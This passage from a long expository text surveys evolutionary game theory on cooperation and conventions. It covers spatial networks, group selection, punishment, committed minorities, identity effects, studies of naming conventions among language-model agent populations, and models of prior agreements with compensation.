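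In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that placing players on a grid often reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though cooperators do better in that game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the population mixes evenly. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, lets readers watch the difference develop. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators form compact patches, and those inside earn enough to make up for losses at the edges. In snowdrift, the best reply to a neighbour who shovels is to stay in the car. Defectors therefore invade the patches until only thin threads of cooperators remain, and if shovelling is costly enough, the threads disappear too.

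One shoveller in a pair is as good as two, so the population loses nothing when the shovellers form only a thin line, as long as each person who stays in the car has shovellers for neighbours. If shovelling disappears altogether, nobody gets home, and playing on a grid has clearly left the population worse off.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether such findings hold more generally. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, then varied the other two payoffs to cover a broad range of games. They ran each game on grids with four, six or eight neighbours and on random networks with the same numbers. They also varied the copying rule:

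- Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and may copy them if they earned more.
- Under the Moran rule, players copy a neighbour or keep their own strategy with probabilities proportional to payoffs.
- Under unconditional imitation, they copy the best neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model.

On grids with eight neighbours, cooperation changed as follows:

| Copying rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
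|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Almost no change | Large increase | Smaller decrease |
| Moran | Almost no change | Small increase | Little change |
| Copy the best neighbour | Increase | Almost full cooperation | Increase |

The benefit for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the focus of most of the literature, practically disappeared unless players copied the best neighbour. The benefit for the stag hunt survived every rule. EvoLudo calls its contrast between the Prisoner's Dilemma and snowdrift very robust, and supports this by varying the shape of the grid and whether players update together or one at a time. Roca and colleagues also found that timing usually mattered little, but that changing the copying rule could reverse the result for snowdrift. This explains why an earlier study in which players copied the best neighbour found that space reduces the number of Hawks.

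Roca and colleagues traced the effect of space to clustering, the probability that two of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Clustering is 0 on a grid with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and 3/7 with eight. The grid with four neighbours gave much the same results as a random network, while the grids with six and eight gave sharply different ones. Redirecting about 1% of the links at random, which greatly shortens the paths across the network but keeps the clustering, made almost no difference to the results.

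Their range of games does not include Skyrms's stag hunt, because a lone stag hunter there gets −3 in their units and their range goes down only to −1. The results therefore show that structure reliably helps when the loss from a failed stag hunt is fairly small, but not what happens when it is large.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, studied games that can change between rounds on networks of any shape, under death–birth updating and weak selection. For example, two neighbours who cooperate might play a more profitable game in the next round. Changing games favoured cooperation when the neighbours played donation games, but not when they played snowdrift or public goods games. In a simpler version, the game switched at random between donation and snowdrift. On a star network, helping cannot evolve in the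 donation game alone, however high the ratio of benefit to cost, but playing snowdrift for any regular share of the time made the required ratio finite. A network's effect on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

### Neighbours who answer instead of copying

In the models so far, players on networks copy each other, which makes neighbours alike. If players choose best replies instead, a network can help them in the concert game.

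Suppose Bach lovers and Stravinsky lovers alternate around a ring, and each person in turn picks the concert that pays best against both neighbours. Accommodating, or going to the neighbours' favourite, is better only if both neighbours insist on their own. Play therefore settles into a pattern in which one or two insisters separate each accommodator from the next. At least two thirds of neighbouring pairs meet, and possibly all. If the insisters all love the same composer, everyone goes to that concert. Otherwise, stretches of the ring where people go to Bach alternate with stretches where they go to Stravinsky, and only the neighbours at the borders miss each other.

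A player's position on the ring now serves as its role. The improvement comes from neighbours settling on different actions, whereas in the donation game it helps when like players interact. Roca and colleagues describe a similar reversal in the snowdrift game. In a study using best replies, a grid raised cooperation for some payoffs and lowered it for others, the opposite of the pattern Hauert and Doebeli found.

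### How fast a convention spreads

When 100 stag hunters all hunt with each other, it takes 25 simultaneous mistakes to turn them to hare, which almost never happens. If they are arranged in a ring and each hunts only with its two neighbours, two adjacent mistakes are enough. Each hunter next to the pair then has one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour, so hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Hare hunting therefore spreads by one hunter on each side every period and takes over the ring in about 50 periods. If each hunter errs 5% of the time, two neighbours err together in about one period in five.

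Ellison's 1993 paper opened up this line of research, and *The spread of innovations in social networks* (Montanari and Saberi, 2010) asked more generally which networks let a new behaviour spread quickly when people benefit from matching others. Most earlier work had used models of epidemics, in which one contact can be enough for transmission. A new convention needs more than one contact to spread to someone whose neighbours mostly follow the old one. The companion paper, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, reports that conventions spread slowly on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly on poorly connected networks that resemble a line or a grid. A small group of neighbours on a grid can adopt the new behaviour and still have most of their contacts within the group, whereas the first adopters on a random network are surrounded by people who haven't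 changed.

On the ring, faster change spreads hare hunting, the worse convention. Which convention spreads can also depend on how players update. If the stag is worth 5 to each hunter, a best replier at the border earns 2.5 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hare still spreads. Under death–birth copying, the σ rule favours stag on the same ring, by 15 to 12. This is because a copier may imitate a stag hunter one step inside the block, who earns the full payoff from both neighbours, whereas a best replier considers only what stag hunting would earn at the border.

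Neither concert convention has this kind of advantage over the other, so different customs can persist side by side. Who holds which position in the network can then decide the outcome. Michael Kearns and colleagues tested this in 2009 with groups of 36 people choosing between two options. Each person could see only their neighbours' current choices, and nobody was paid unless the whole group agreed within a minute. Some participants earned more if the group agreed on one option, and some earned more if it agreed on the other. In certain networks, the option that only a minority preferred won consistently. Participants also did better when they knew that others had opposing incentives.

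Whether people can choose their neighbours also matters. In 2021, Sanjeev Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment in which everybody wanted to match others but preferred different actions. When the experimenters fixed who interacted with whom, participants tended to conform to the majority's favourite. When participants chose their own links, they more often kept to different actions. Theory allowed both outcomes in both conditions. Choosing links lets people avoid the conflict by meeting others with the same tastes, which is also a kind of assortment. This works because these games reward matching, so two people with the same favourite have no conflict to resolve. Pairing two insisters with different favourites would not solve the problem.

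### Competition between groups

Group selection is the idea that groups, as well as individuals, compete. Its usual weakness is that groups of helpers cannot keep defectors out, even though they earn more than groups of defectors. Taylor and Nowak analyse a model in which successful groups grow and split, and each split eliminates another group at random. With m groups of up to n members, helping is stable in the donation game when m/(m + n) is above 1/3, which means that n is less than 2m.

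When selection is weak and there are many large groups, their model adds two payoff tables together: the ordinary one, weighted by group size, and one for contests between uniform groups, weighted by the number of groups. In Skyrms's stag hunt, members of a uniform stag group earn 4 and members of a uniform hare group earn 3, so the second table favours stag. If the number of groups equals the group size, the share of stag hunters above which stag spreads falls from 3/4 to 1/2. In the concert game, uniform groups of insisters and of accommodators both earn nothing, so the second table contains only zeros and the stable mixture stays at two thirds.

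Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in 1990 that group selection works more easily when there are several stable states, because selection within each group then preserves the differences between groups. In a stag hunt, a few newcomers do better to hunt whatever their new group hunts, whether stag or hare. The groups therefore remain different, and those with the better convention can survive longer or send out more settlers. Boyd and Richerson found that this can work even if groups are large and migration is substantial. It is enough for a failed group to break up and its members to disperse, so nobody has to die.

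They identified two main conditions. The settlers of a new place must come largely from one group, and selection within groups must be strong compared with migration. Both matter in the stag hunt. If half the settlers come from a stag-hunting group and half from a hare-hunting group, the new group will hunt hare, because stag hunting needs a three-quarters majority. Migration can be represented by replacing a share μ of a stag-hunting group with hare hunters in each unit of time:

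$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,[(1-x)(4x-3) - \mu].$$

The first term in the brackets is at most 1/16, so the group keeps hunting stag only if μ is below about 6%. A hare-hunting group keeps hunting hare even if stag hunters arrive at a rate of up to 56%. If migration is between these two rates, every group ends up hunting hare before competition can favour the better convention. In the donation game, the first term would be −(1 − x), which is never positive, so helping declines even without migration.

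The process may also be slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographic records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would need some 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Boyd and Richerson later described a faster route that doesn't require any group to fail, in which people copy members of neighbouring groups who are visibly better off.

Competition between groups should favour groups that have a concert convention over groups without one, since their average payoffs are 1.5 and 2/3 respectively. It gives no reason to expect Bach rather than Stravinsky, because both conventions average 1.5. If some groups have discovered jazz, which is worth 1.6 to each friend, jazz could spread because of their small advantage. Group competition depends on the group's total payoff, not on how members divide it. In Hwang and colleagues' example of contracts between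 rich and poor, it would favour the equal contract, which yields 6 in total, over the unequal one, which yields 5. If the unequal contract gave the rich person 6 instead of 4, its total would be 7 and group competition would favour it, although the poor person would still get only 1.

Copying successful neighbours doesn't settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky either. A Bach lover in a Stravinsky group earns 1 and can see Bach lovers across the border earning 2 by insisting on Bach. A Stravinsky lover in the Bach group can likewise see Stravinsky lovers across the border earning 2 by insisting on Stravinsky. If both copy what they see, more people on the disadvantaged side of each group insist on their own favourite, so more pairs in both groups spend the evening apart and neither convention spreads.

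## Punishment, reward and shifting an established outcome

Group members can maintain a custom by penalising anyone who departs from it, and outsiders can try to change one by paying people to behave differently. The effect of either depends on whether the custom would be stable without the penalties or payments.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Suppose ten people play the donation game in random pairs every day, and everyone sees what the others did. Any member can give up 0.2 to fine another member 0.5. If nine members help and fine anyone who doesn't, the tenth saves 1 by not helping but loses 4.5 in fines, so helping becomes the best reply.

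The weakness is that fining also lowers the punisher's own payoff. If each member accidentally fails to help one day in twenty, a punisher has on average 0.45 offenders a day to fine and loses 0.09 doing so. Someone who helps but never fines avoids this loss and suffers no penalty, so this type spreads. Once only one other member still fines, a defector saves 1 by not helping and loses 0.5 in fines, so helping collapses. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit.

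Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that a broader rule can close this gap. Members help, and they fine anyone who breaks any part of the rule, including the requirement to fine. On 37% of days, at least one of the other nine fails to help, and a member who doesn't fine them now loses 4.5. Not fining therefore brings an expected loss of about 1.7 a day and saves only 0.09. The rule also covers people who fail to fine those who fail to fine, and so on, so it needs no further levels.

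The benefit of helping, which is 3, doesn't affect whether the rule is stable, because a member compares only the cost of obeying with the fines for disobeying. A rule requiring everyone to burn something worth 1 each day would be just as stable, as would a rule requiring any other pointless act that costs less than 4.5. That is the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title. With accidents and fines included, members of the helping group average about 1.6 a day, while members of the burning group average about −1.3 and would do better with no rule.

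The rule is also hard to establish. If nobody makes mistakes, a member who starts to follow it loses 1 by helping and 0.2 for each of the others who doesn't follow it, but avoids losing 0.5 for each one who does. Following the rule is therefore better only if more than four of the other nine already follow it. Punishment, like repetition, turns the donation game into a coordination problem, but with punishment the population could coordinate on almost any rule.

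Punishers may find it easier to get started if they act together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model of collective punishment by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles. In the model, group members signal that they are willing to punish and do so only if enough others have signalled too, so a lone punisher doesn't have to take on the whole group.

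Competition between groups is the usual explanation for why enforced customs so often seem useful. In 2003, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson pointed out that helping lowers a member's payoff by 1 however many defectors there are, whereas fining lowers it less as offenders become rarer. If members fail to help one day in a hundred instead of one in twenty, fining lowers a punisher's payoff by about 0.02 a day. Selection within a group then works only weakly against punishers, and a modest amount of competition between groups can outweigh it. Groups that enforce helping should also outlast groups that enforce burning. But the estimates from New Guinea suggested that this sorting may take centuries, and it doesn't distinguish between customs that produce the same total payoff.

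### Fines where a convention already exists

In the concert game, anyone who departs from the convention already does worse, so a fine for departing changes little from day to day. It mainly makes the convention harder to overturn.

Suppose every pair goes to Bach, and anyone who goes to Stravinsky pays a fine f. If a share s of the Stravinsky lovers defy the convention, a Bach lover earns 2(1 − s) by going to Bach and s − f by going to Stravinsky. Bach lovers therefore give way only if

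$$s > \frac{2+f}{3}.$$

Without a fine, two thirds of the Stravinsky lovers have to defy the convention before Bach lovers give way, which was 14 out of 20 in the earlier example. A fine of 0.5 on Bach lovers who give way raises this to 17. With a fine of 1, Bach lovers won't give way even if all 20 defy the convention. Nobody pays the fine while the convention holds, so the favoured side can make its position permanent at almost no cost.

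A fine can also preserve an outcome that everyone dislikes. If a group of hare hunters fines anyone who hunts stag an amount f, stag hunting spreads only if more than (3 + f)/4 of the group already hunts stag. With a fine of 1, that share would have to exceed 100%. Fining hare hunters instead lowers the threshold to (3 − f)/4, or one half with a fine of 1. But few people would want to impose that fine in a group where almost everyone hunts hare.

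Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied laboratory societies in which preferences gradually shifted away from the established norm. Each participant had to weigh the benefit of deviating against the penalty for not conforming. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it so high that harmful norms persisted.

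A simple calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters so much. Suppose that a person gains g by adopting a new behaviour and loses c whenever they meet someone who behaves differently. If a share s of the others have already changed, changing is better when

$$s > \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{g}{c}\right).$$

With g = 1, a quarter of the others must change first if the penalty is 2, and 40% if it is 5. If the penalty is below 1, anyone can change alone. The threshold falls as g grows over time, but a group with a high penalty may keep the old norm long after everyone would prefer the new one.

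Andreoni and colleagues' threshold model correctly predicted whether norms would change in 96% of the experimental societies. People who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others. Interventions that gave participants a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most societies abandon a harmful norm. Reassuring messages have a similar effect in the stag hunt.

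### Temporary and permanent payments

In the donation game, a payment to helpers works only if it exceeds the cost of helping, which is 1. It must also be permanent, because without it not helping earns 1 more than helping. A tax could fund the payment, and only the cost of collecting the tax would reduce the average payoff. A fine of more than 1 on defectors costs less to run because nobody pays it while everyone helps, but the threat of the fine must remain.

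In the stag hunt, a payment of s to each stag hunter moves the border between the basins of attraction from 3/4 to (3 − s)/4. A payment of 1 is enough if half the population already hunts stag, but more than 3 is needed if almost nobody does. If 1% hunt stag and each stag hunter receives 3.5, then under the replicator equation the share of stag hunters passes 3/4 after about 5.6 units of time, and the payments can stop. By then they total about 2.5 per member of the population. Each member then gains 1 per unit of time for as long as stag hunting lasts.

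Insurance would be cheaper still. If stag hunters receive 3 only when their partner hunts hare, hunting stag earns 4x + 3(1 − x), or 3 + x, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare whenever there are any stag hunters. Claims fall to zero as hare hunters disappear. Insurance is much less effective in the donation game. If a helper receives 4 whenever the partner doesn't help, the population settles at 75% helpers, and claims continue indefinitely at 0.75 per member. Full cooperation is out of reach because defectors earn more than helpers once more than 75% of the population helps.

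In the concert game, a temporary payment can permanently shift the outcome in one group's favor. Suppose two groups have settled on Stravinsky, and a sponsor pays slightly more than 1 to anyone who goes to Bach. A Bach lover now gets more from going to Bach alone than from joining the others at Stravinsky. Bach lovers switch, Stravinsky lovers follow, and the Bach convention remains when the payment ends. The total payoff is the same as before, but each Bach lover gains 1 an evening and each Stravinsky lover loses 1.

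Rewarding whoever gives way, whichever concert they prefer, can raise the average payoff only slightly, though it might seem fairer. In a single population without roles, paying 0.5 to accommodators lowers the share of insisters from two thirds to one half. Half of the pairs then meet, and the average payoff, not counting the reward, rises from 0.67 to 0.75, which is half of what a convention yields. A payment above 2 makes everyone accommodate, and no pairs meet. This kind of reward suits a game in which more of one action is always better, but the concert game needs one insister and one accommodator in every pair.

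### Committed minorities

People can also try to change a custom by refusing to follow it. Experiments test this with a committed minority, a group whose members always use the new convention whatever the others do.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group quickly settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then added confederates who always used a different one.

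In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name. In one matched pair, the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread only in the group with the extra one.

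A committed quarter of the population is enough to establish the new name, even though choosing it is better only if more than half of one's partners use it. This is possible because people remember a limited number of encounters. Centola and colleagues' model assumes that people choose the best reply to roughly their last 12 encounters, which correctly predicted 80% of choices. If 25% of the population is committed, about 3% of the others will by chance have met mostly users of the new name and will adopt it. That raises the share of users, so more people meet mostly users and adopt the name in turn. With 21% committed, the spread stalls when about 2% of the others have adopted the name. The tipping point in a large population is about 24%.

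Longer memories make such runs rarer and raise the threshold. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. When they added a bias towards the established convention to their model, the required minority was only slightly larger.

The same calculation gives very different results for other games. Suppose that everyone who isn't committed chooses the best reply to their last 12 encounters and tosses a coin if there is a tie. In a large population, the committed share needed to change what everyone does is then approximately as follows:

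| Game | Change | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching names | Old name to new name | 24% |
| Stag hunt | Stag to hare | 4% |
| Stag hunt | Hare to stag | 53% |
| Donation game | Not helping to helping | No share is enough |

Hunting stag is the best reply only if more than nine of the last 12 partners hunted stag. A few committed hare hunters can therefore end a custom of hunting stag, but establishing that custom takes a majority committed to it.

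In the one-shot donation game, committed helpers make everyone else better off but don't change anyone's best reply. If 25% of the population always helps, the others average 0.75 by not helping and −0.25 by helping. If 99% always help, the remaining 1% still earn 1 more by not helping. In a coordination problem, by contrast, each additional person who follows the new convention makes it more worthwhile for others to follow.

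The outcome changes when people copy carelessly. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, people sometimes copy a person who earns less, and a committed 25% would lead another 15% of the population to help. With β = 0.1, payoffs hardly affect whom people copy, and everyone would end up helping because only the committed never change their behaviour. But a committed group would spread any behaviour this way, and helping would decline again if the group left.

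Repetition gives the donation game two stable outcomes, so committed players who reciprocate can tip a population from defection to cooperation. When the game lasts three rounds on average, tit-for-tat spreads once more than a quarter of the population plays it, so a committed group just over that size is enough. The similarity to Centola and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.

### When people differ

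In Centola and colleagues' experiment, the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, asked what happens when people do prefer one option, with female genital cutting in mind. Families have an interest in conforming because cutting affects their daughters' marriage prospects, but they differ in how much they value the practice or fear its health risks.

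If all families are alike, there is one tipping point. A campaign that persuades more than that share of families can stop, because the rest will follow. If families differ, each has its own threshold, the share of others who must abandon the practice before it does. Let F(q) be the proportion of families whose threshold is at or below q. Then the share that has abandoned the practice changes according to

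$$q_{t+1} = F(q_t).$$

Depending on the shape of F, there may be no tipping point at all, even though every family wants to match the others.

In Philip Neary's language game, a change can stall partway. With the payoffs used earlier, people switch to their preferred language once a third of the others use it, and to the other language once two thirds do. Suppose everybody speaks the first language, half the population would prefer the second, and a campaign converts 34% of people, chosen at random. The rest of those who prefer the second language follow, which takes its share to 67%, and then everyone else switches. If only 40% of people prefer the second language, the same campaign raises its share to only 60%, and the remaining people don't switch. The campaign would have to convert about 45% of people for everyone to switch.

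Whom a campaign persuades can matter as much as how many. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that a campaign persuades 20% of families to abandon the practice for good:

| Families persuaded | Total share after each round |
|---|---|
| The most willing | 20%, 20%, 20%, … |
| A random sample | 20%, 36%, 49%, 59%, … and eventually 100% |
| The most resistant | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |

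A campaign that persuades the most willing people reaches those who would have followed others anyway, and everyone left has a threshold above 20%. Efferson and colleagues proved that, if everyone targeted responds, targeting people at random never does worse than targeting the most willing, and targeting the most resistant never does worse than targeting at random. Yet campaigns against cutting have traditionally worked with communities that already favoured abandoning it.

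In practice, Efferson and colleagues report from a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, resistant people are also the least likely to respond. Adding this to the model removes much of the advantage of targeting them. People also mix mostly with others who share their views. This can give a new custom a foothold, as the clusters on a ring did, but makes it harder for the custom to spread beyond that group. Efferson and colleagues recommend targeting a random sample as the most reliable choice overall. In their simulations, however, the original distribution of preferences mattered more than anything the campaign did. When most people initially resisted change, few others followed, no matter whom the campaign targeted.

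In one model, the members of two groups imitate their own group and avoid resembling the other. The groups can then settle on opposite customs, in which case a campaign promoting one custom to the whole population has little effect beyond the people it reaches directly.

### When a choice signals loyalty

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested the role of identity around the 2020 US presidential election. They analysed data from 805 people in 68 groups, each either all Republican or all Democratic. Groups started with 12 members, who met in random pairs and chose between two options, earning 200 points for matching and 50 for not matching. Some groups saw the options labelled with the symbols @ and #, and others saw pictures of a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden. The labels did not affect the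 payoffs.

After a norm had formed, half of the members began to receive 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. The incentives for the other half stayed the same.

With neutral labels, about 85% of members were choosing the new option by the end, including 94% of those with the new incentive and 76% of those without it. With the political pictures, only 66% of those with the incentive and 22% of those without it switched. The pictures had helped these groups agree quickly at the start, since every group chose its own candidate. Republican groups kept choosing the picture of a triumphant Trump even after the news networks had called the election for Biden.

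The labels had such a large effect partly because the experiment was finely balanced. A member without the new incentive had 11 possible partners, six of whom had it. If all six switched, the new option earned about 132 points on average and the old one about 118. If just one held out, these figures were reversed. With the political labels, loyalty led about two of the six to hold out, so even members without the incentive who cared only about money had no reason to switch.

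Everyone in a group had the same party affiliation, so the disagreement was between members whose payoffs now favoured change and members whose payoffs didn't. Both the disagreement and the extra payments lasted until the end of the game, so the experiment doesn't test whether the neutral groups' new norm would have survived without the payments. The payoffs suggest it would have, because matching the majority would again have been best for everyone.

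### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of language-model agents. In most experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent received a description of its last five encounters and chose a name, earning 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Although the prompt didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population, the groups reached a shared convention, in most cases within 15 rounds.

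After a population had settled on one of two names, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already established. In one case, with Llama 3.1, the population abandoned one of the names without any committed agents.

These differences arose even though both names had the same payoffs and the agents showed no clear preference between them on their first move. A preference appeared once they had some history. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this gave the two conventions basins of attraction of very different sizes.

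Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed this up in larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, and used these probabilities in simulations. In small groups, early luck often decided the winning word. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, the same word won every time the group reached agreement. For one pair of words, Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so testing a single agent would have predicted the wrong convention.

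Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the probabilities recorded from the same four models. For most models, a committed minority overturned a convention more easily on a network than in an evenly mixed population. With Phi-4, for example, the median share needed to displace the stronger word fell from 29% with even mixing to 13% when each agent had four neighbours. With Llama 3.1, however, it rose from 24% to 31%.

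The position of the committed agents made a larger difference. On a network where a few agents had many connections, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected. In all three cases, the committed agents held roughly a sixth of all connections. The best-connected 2.5% of agents, for example, averaged about 55 connections each, compared with about nine for the whole network. The result therefore depended more on how often the other agents met someone committed than on how many committed agents there were.

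These studies used models released between 2023 and early 2025, so the exact thresholds may not apply to newer ones. The results are also an uncertain guide to human behaviour. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently and show biases when they stand in for people in social simulations. In all of these naming games, both conventions were worth the same to every agent. In the concert game, a committed minority would face opponents who lose by giving way. The Bach lovers were in that position, and it took 14 of 20 Stravinsky lovers to move them.

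## Agreements made in advance, with compensation

People who lose by giving way, as the Bach lovers did, may do so more readily if the other side offers them something in return, and agreeing on the terms beforehand keeps the two sides from spending evenings apart. Advance agreements can also help in the donation game, where a promise to help is believable only if breaking it would leave the player worse off than keeping it.

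### A price for breaking a promise

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models such promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. A proposer offers to cooperate if the partner will too, and pays ε to set up the agreement. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer δ. If the partner refuses, the two don't play and both get nothing.

Proposers share the population with four other types. Helpers accept any agreement and always help, while defectors refuse every agreement. Fake committers accept and then defect. Free-riders help if someone else has set up an agreement and defect otherwise. With the usual donation payoffs and ε = 1, a proposer's encounters come out like this:

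| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Helper | 1 | 2 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | δ − 2 | 3 − δ |
| Free-rider | 1 | 2 |

When two proposers meet, either may end up paying the set-up cost, so each pays half of it on average. Han and colleagues worked out when proposers are risk dominant against all three types that defect:

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{2}{3}(R-P), \qquad \delta > \tfrac{1}{2}(T-R+P-S) + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon.$$

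Here ε must be below 4/3 because of the free-riders. When ε is 1, a proposer earns 1.5 + 1 from one meeting with a proposer and one with a free-rider, while a free-rider earns 2 + 0. The proposer's lead shrinks as ε rises and disappears at 4/3. Because of the fake committers, δ must be above 1.75 when ε is 1.

In the simulations, once the compensation δ was high enough, raising it further made almost no difference, but the set-up cost ε still had a large effect. Fines without a prior agreement had to be much harsher to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. When ε was about 0.05, the fine had to be about 14. When ε was large, fines worked better because they also punished free-riders.

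Proposers never dominate the population permanently. A helper among proposers earns 2 while the proposers earn 1.5, so helpers can replace them. Defectors can then replace the helpers, and proposers can replace the defectors. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to unconditional helpers.

To deal with free-riders, proposers can ask partners to pay half the set-up cost and refuse to play with those who won't. The limit on ε then rises from 4/3 to 4, and the δ needed at ε = 1 falls to 1.25. However, *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* reports that proposers who can't tell in advance who will accept an agreement need the free-riders who do accept as allies to isolate defectors.

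All this assumes that someone makes promise-breakers pay. If half of them pay nothing, the average payment is δ/2, so at ε = 1 the nominal δ has to be above 3.5. One advantage of agreements over ordinary fines is that only people who agreed to the terms can be liable. In models where defectors can punish cooperators, such punishment destroys cooperation. Han (2016), in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, found that prior agreements limit this effect, and that agreements and punishment together produce more cooperation than agreements alone.

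### Agreeing on who does what

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have only one outcome to agree on, mutual cooperation. Ogbo and colleagues studied advance agreements with compensation in a game with two such outcomes, where two firms in the same market each choose a technology. The high technology, H, has benefit $b_H$ and cost $c_H$, and the low technology, L, has benefit $b_L$ and cost $c_L$. Each firm gets the full benefit of its technology if the two choose differently, but only a fraction α of it if they choose the same one, so a lower α means fiercer competition.

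| | Rival adopts H | Rival adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt H** | $a = \alpha b_H - c_H$ | $b = b_H - c_H$ |
| **Adopt L** | $c = b_L - c_L$ | $d = \alpha b_L - c_L$ |

There are eight strategies, an H version and an L version of each of four types. Proposers offer an agreement under which they adopt their own technology and the partner adopts the other. Acceptors accept and keep any agreement they are offered. Refusers reject every agreement, and fake committers accept agreements and then break them. As in the earlier model, setting up an agreement costs the proposer ε, and breaking one costs δ.

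Agreements also include a second payment, which has no counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whoever ends up with H earns more, so that firm compensates the other. A proposer who wants H pays θ₁ to the partner, and a proposer who offers to take L receives θ₂. Ogbo and colleagues call the deal fair if both firms end up with the same amount after the set-up cost. That requires

$$b-\varepsilon-\theta_1 = c+\theta_1, \qquad c-\varepsilon+\theta_2 = b-\theta_2,$$

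which gives

$$\theta_1=\frac{b-c-\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \theta_2=\frac{b-c+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Suppose $b_H$ = 6, $b_L$ = 2, both technologies cost 1, α = 0.5 and the set-up cost ε is 1. Then an H firm earns 5 against an L firm, which earns 1. Two H firms earn 2 each, and two L firms earn 0 each. A proposer who takes H pays the set-up cost and gives the partner 1.5, so the proposer keeps 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the partner gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A proposer who takes L spends its profit of 1 on the set-up cost and receives 2.5 from the partner, who keeps 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

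Proposers of fair deals are risk dominant against acceptors and refusers if

$$\varepsilon < b + c - 2\max(a,d).$$

In words, half of a coordinated pair's earnings, after the set-up cost, must exceed what a firm gets when both choose the same technology. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma condition for proposers who insist on sharing the cost, ε < 2(R − P), with (b + c)/2 in place of R and the larger of a and d in place of P. The two conditions match because the fair payment makes the partner bear half of ε, so nobody can free-ride on the set-up cost.

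In the example, the condition becomes α < (8 − ε)/12. Agreements are therefore viable for α below 0.658 if ε is 0.1, below 0.583 if ε is 1, and below 0.5 if ε is 2. Ogbo and colleagues found that the effect of agreements on the population's average payoff also depends strongly on how severe the competition is and on how much the two firms gain together by coordinating. The payoff table shows how large the effect can be. The table below sets the average payoff that the replicator equation predicts without agreements against the 2.5 that fair agreements bring when ε is 1:

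| α | Share adopting H without agreements | Average payoff without agreements | With fair agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Agreements are most useful in highly competitive markets, where two firms that both adopt H do very badly. When α reaches 0.6, agreements are a waste of money because two firms that both adopt H hardly reduce each other's profits.

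### Which game the firms are playing

In the third row of the table, everyone adopts H because the game has changed. Adopting L is the best reply to H only if c is greater than a, which for $b_H$ = 6 means 1 > 6α − 1, or α < 1/3. Below this value, the firms play an anti-coordination game like the concert game. Above it, H is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both adopting H is the only stable outcome.

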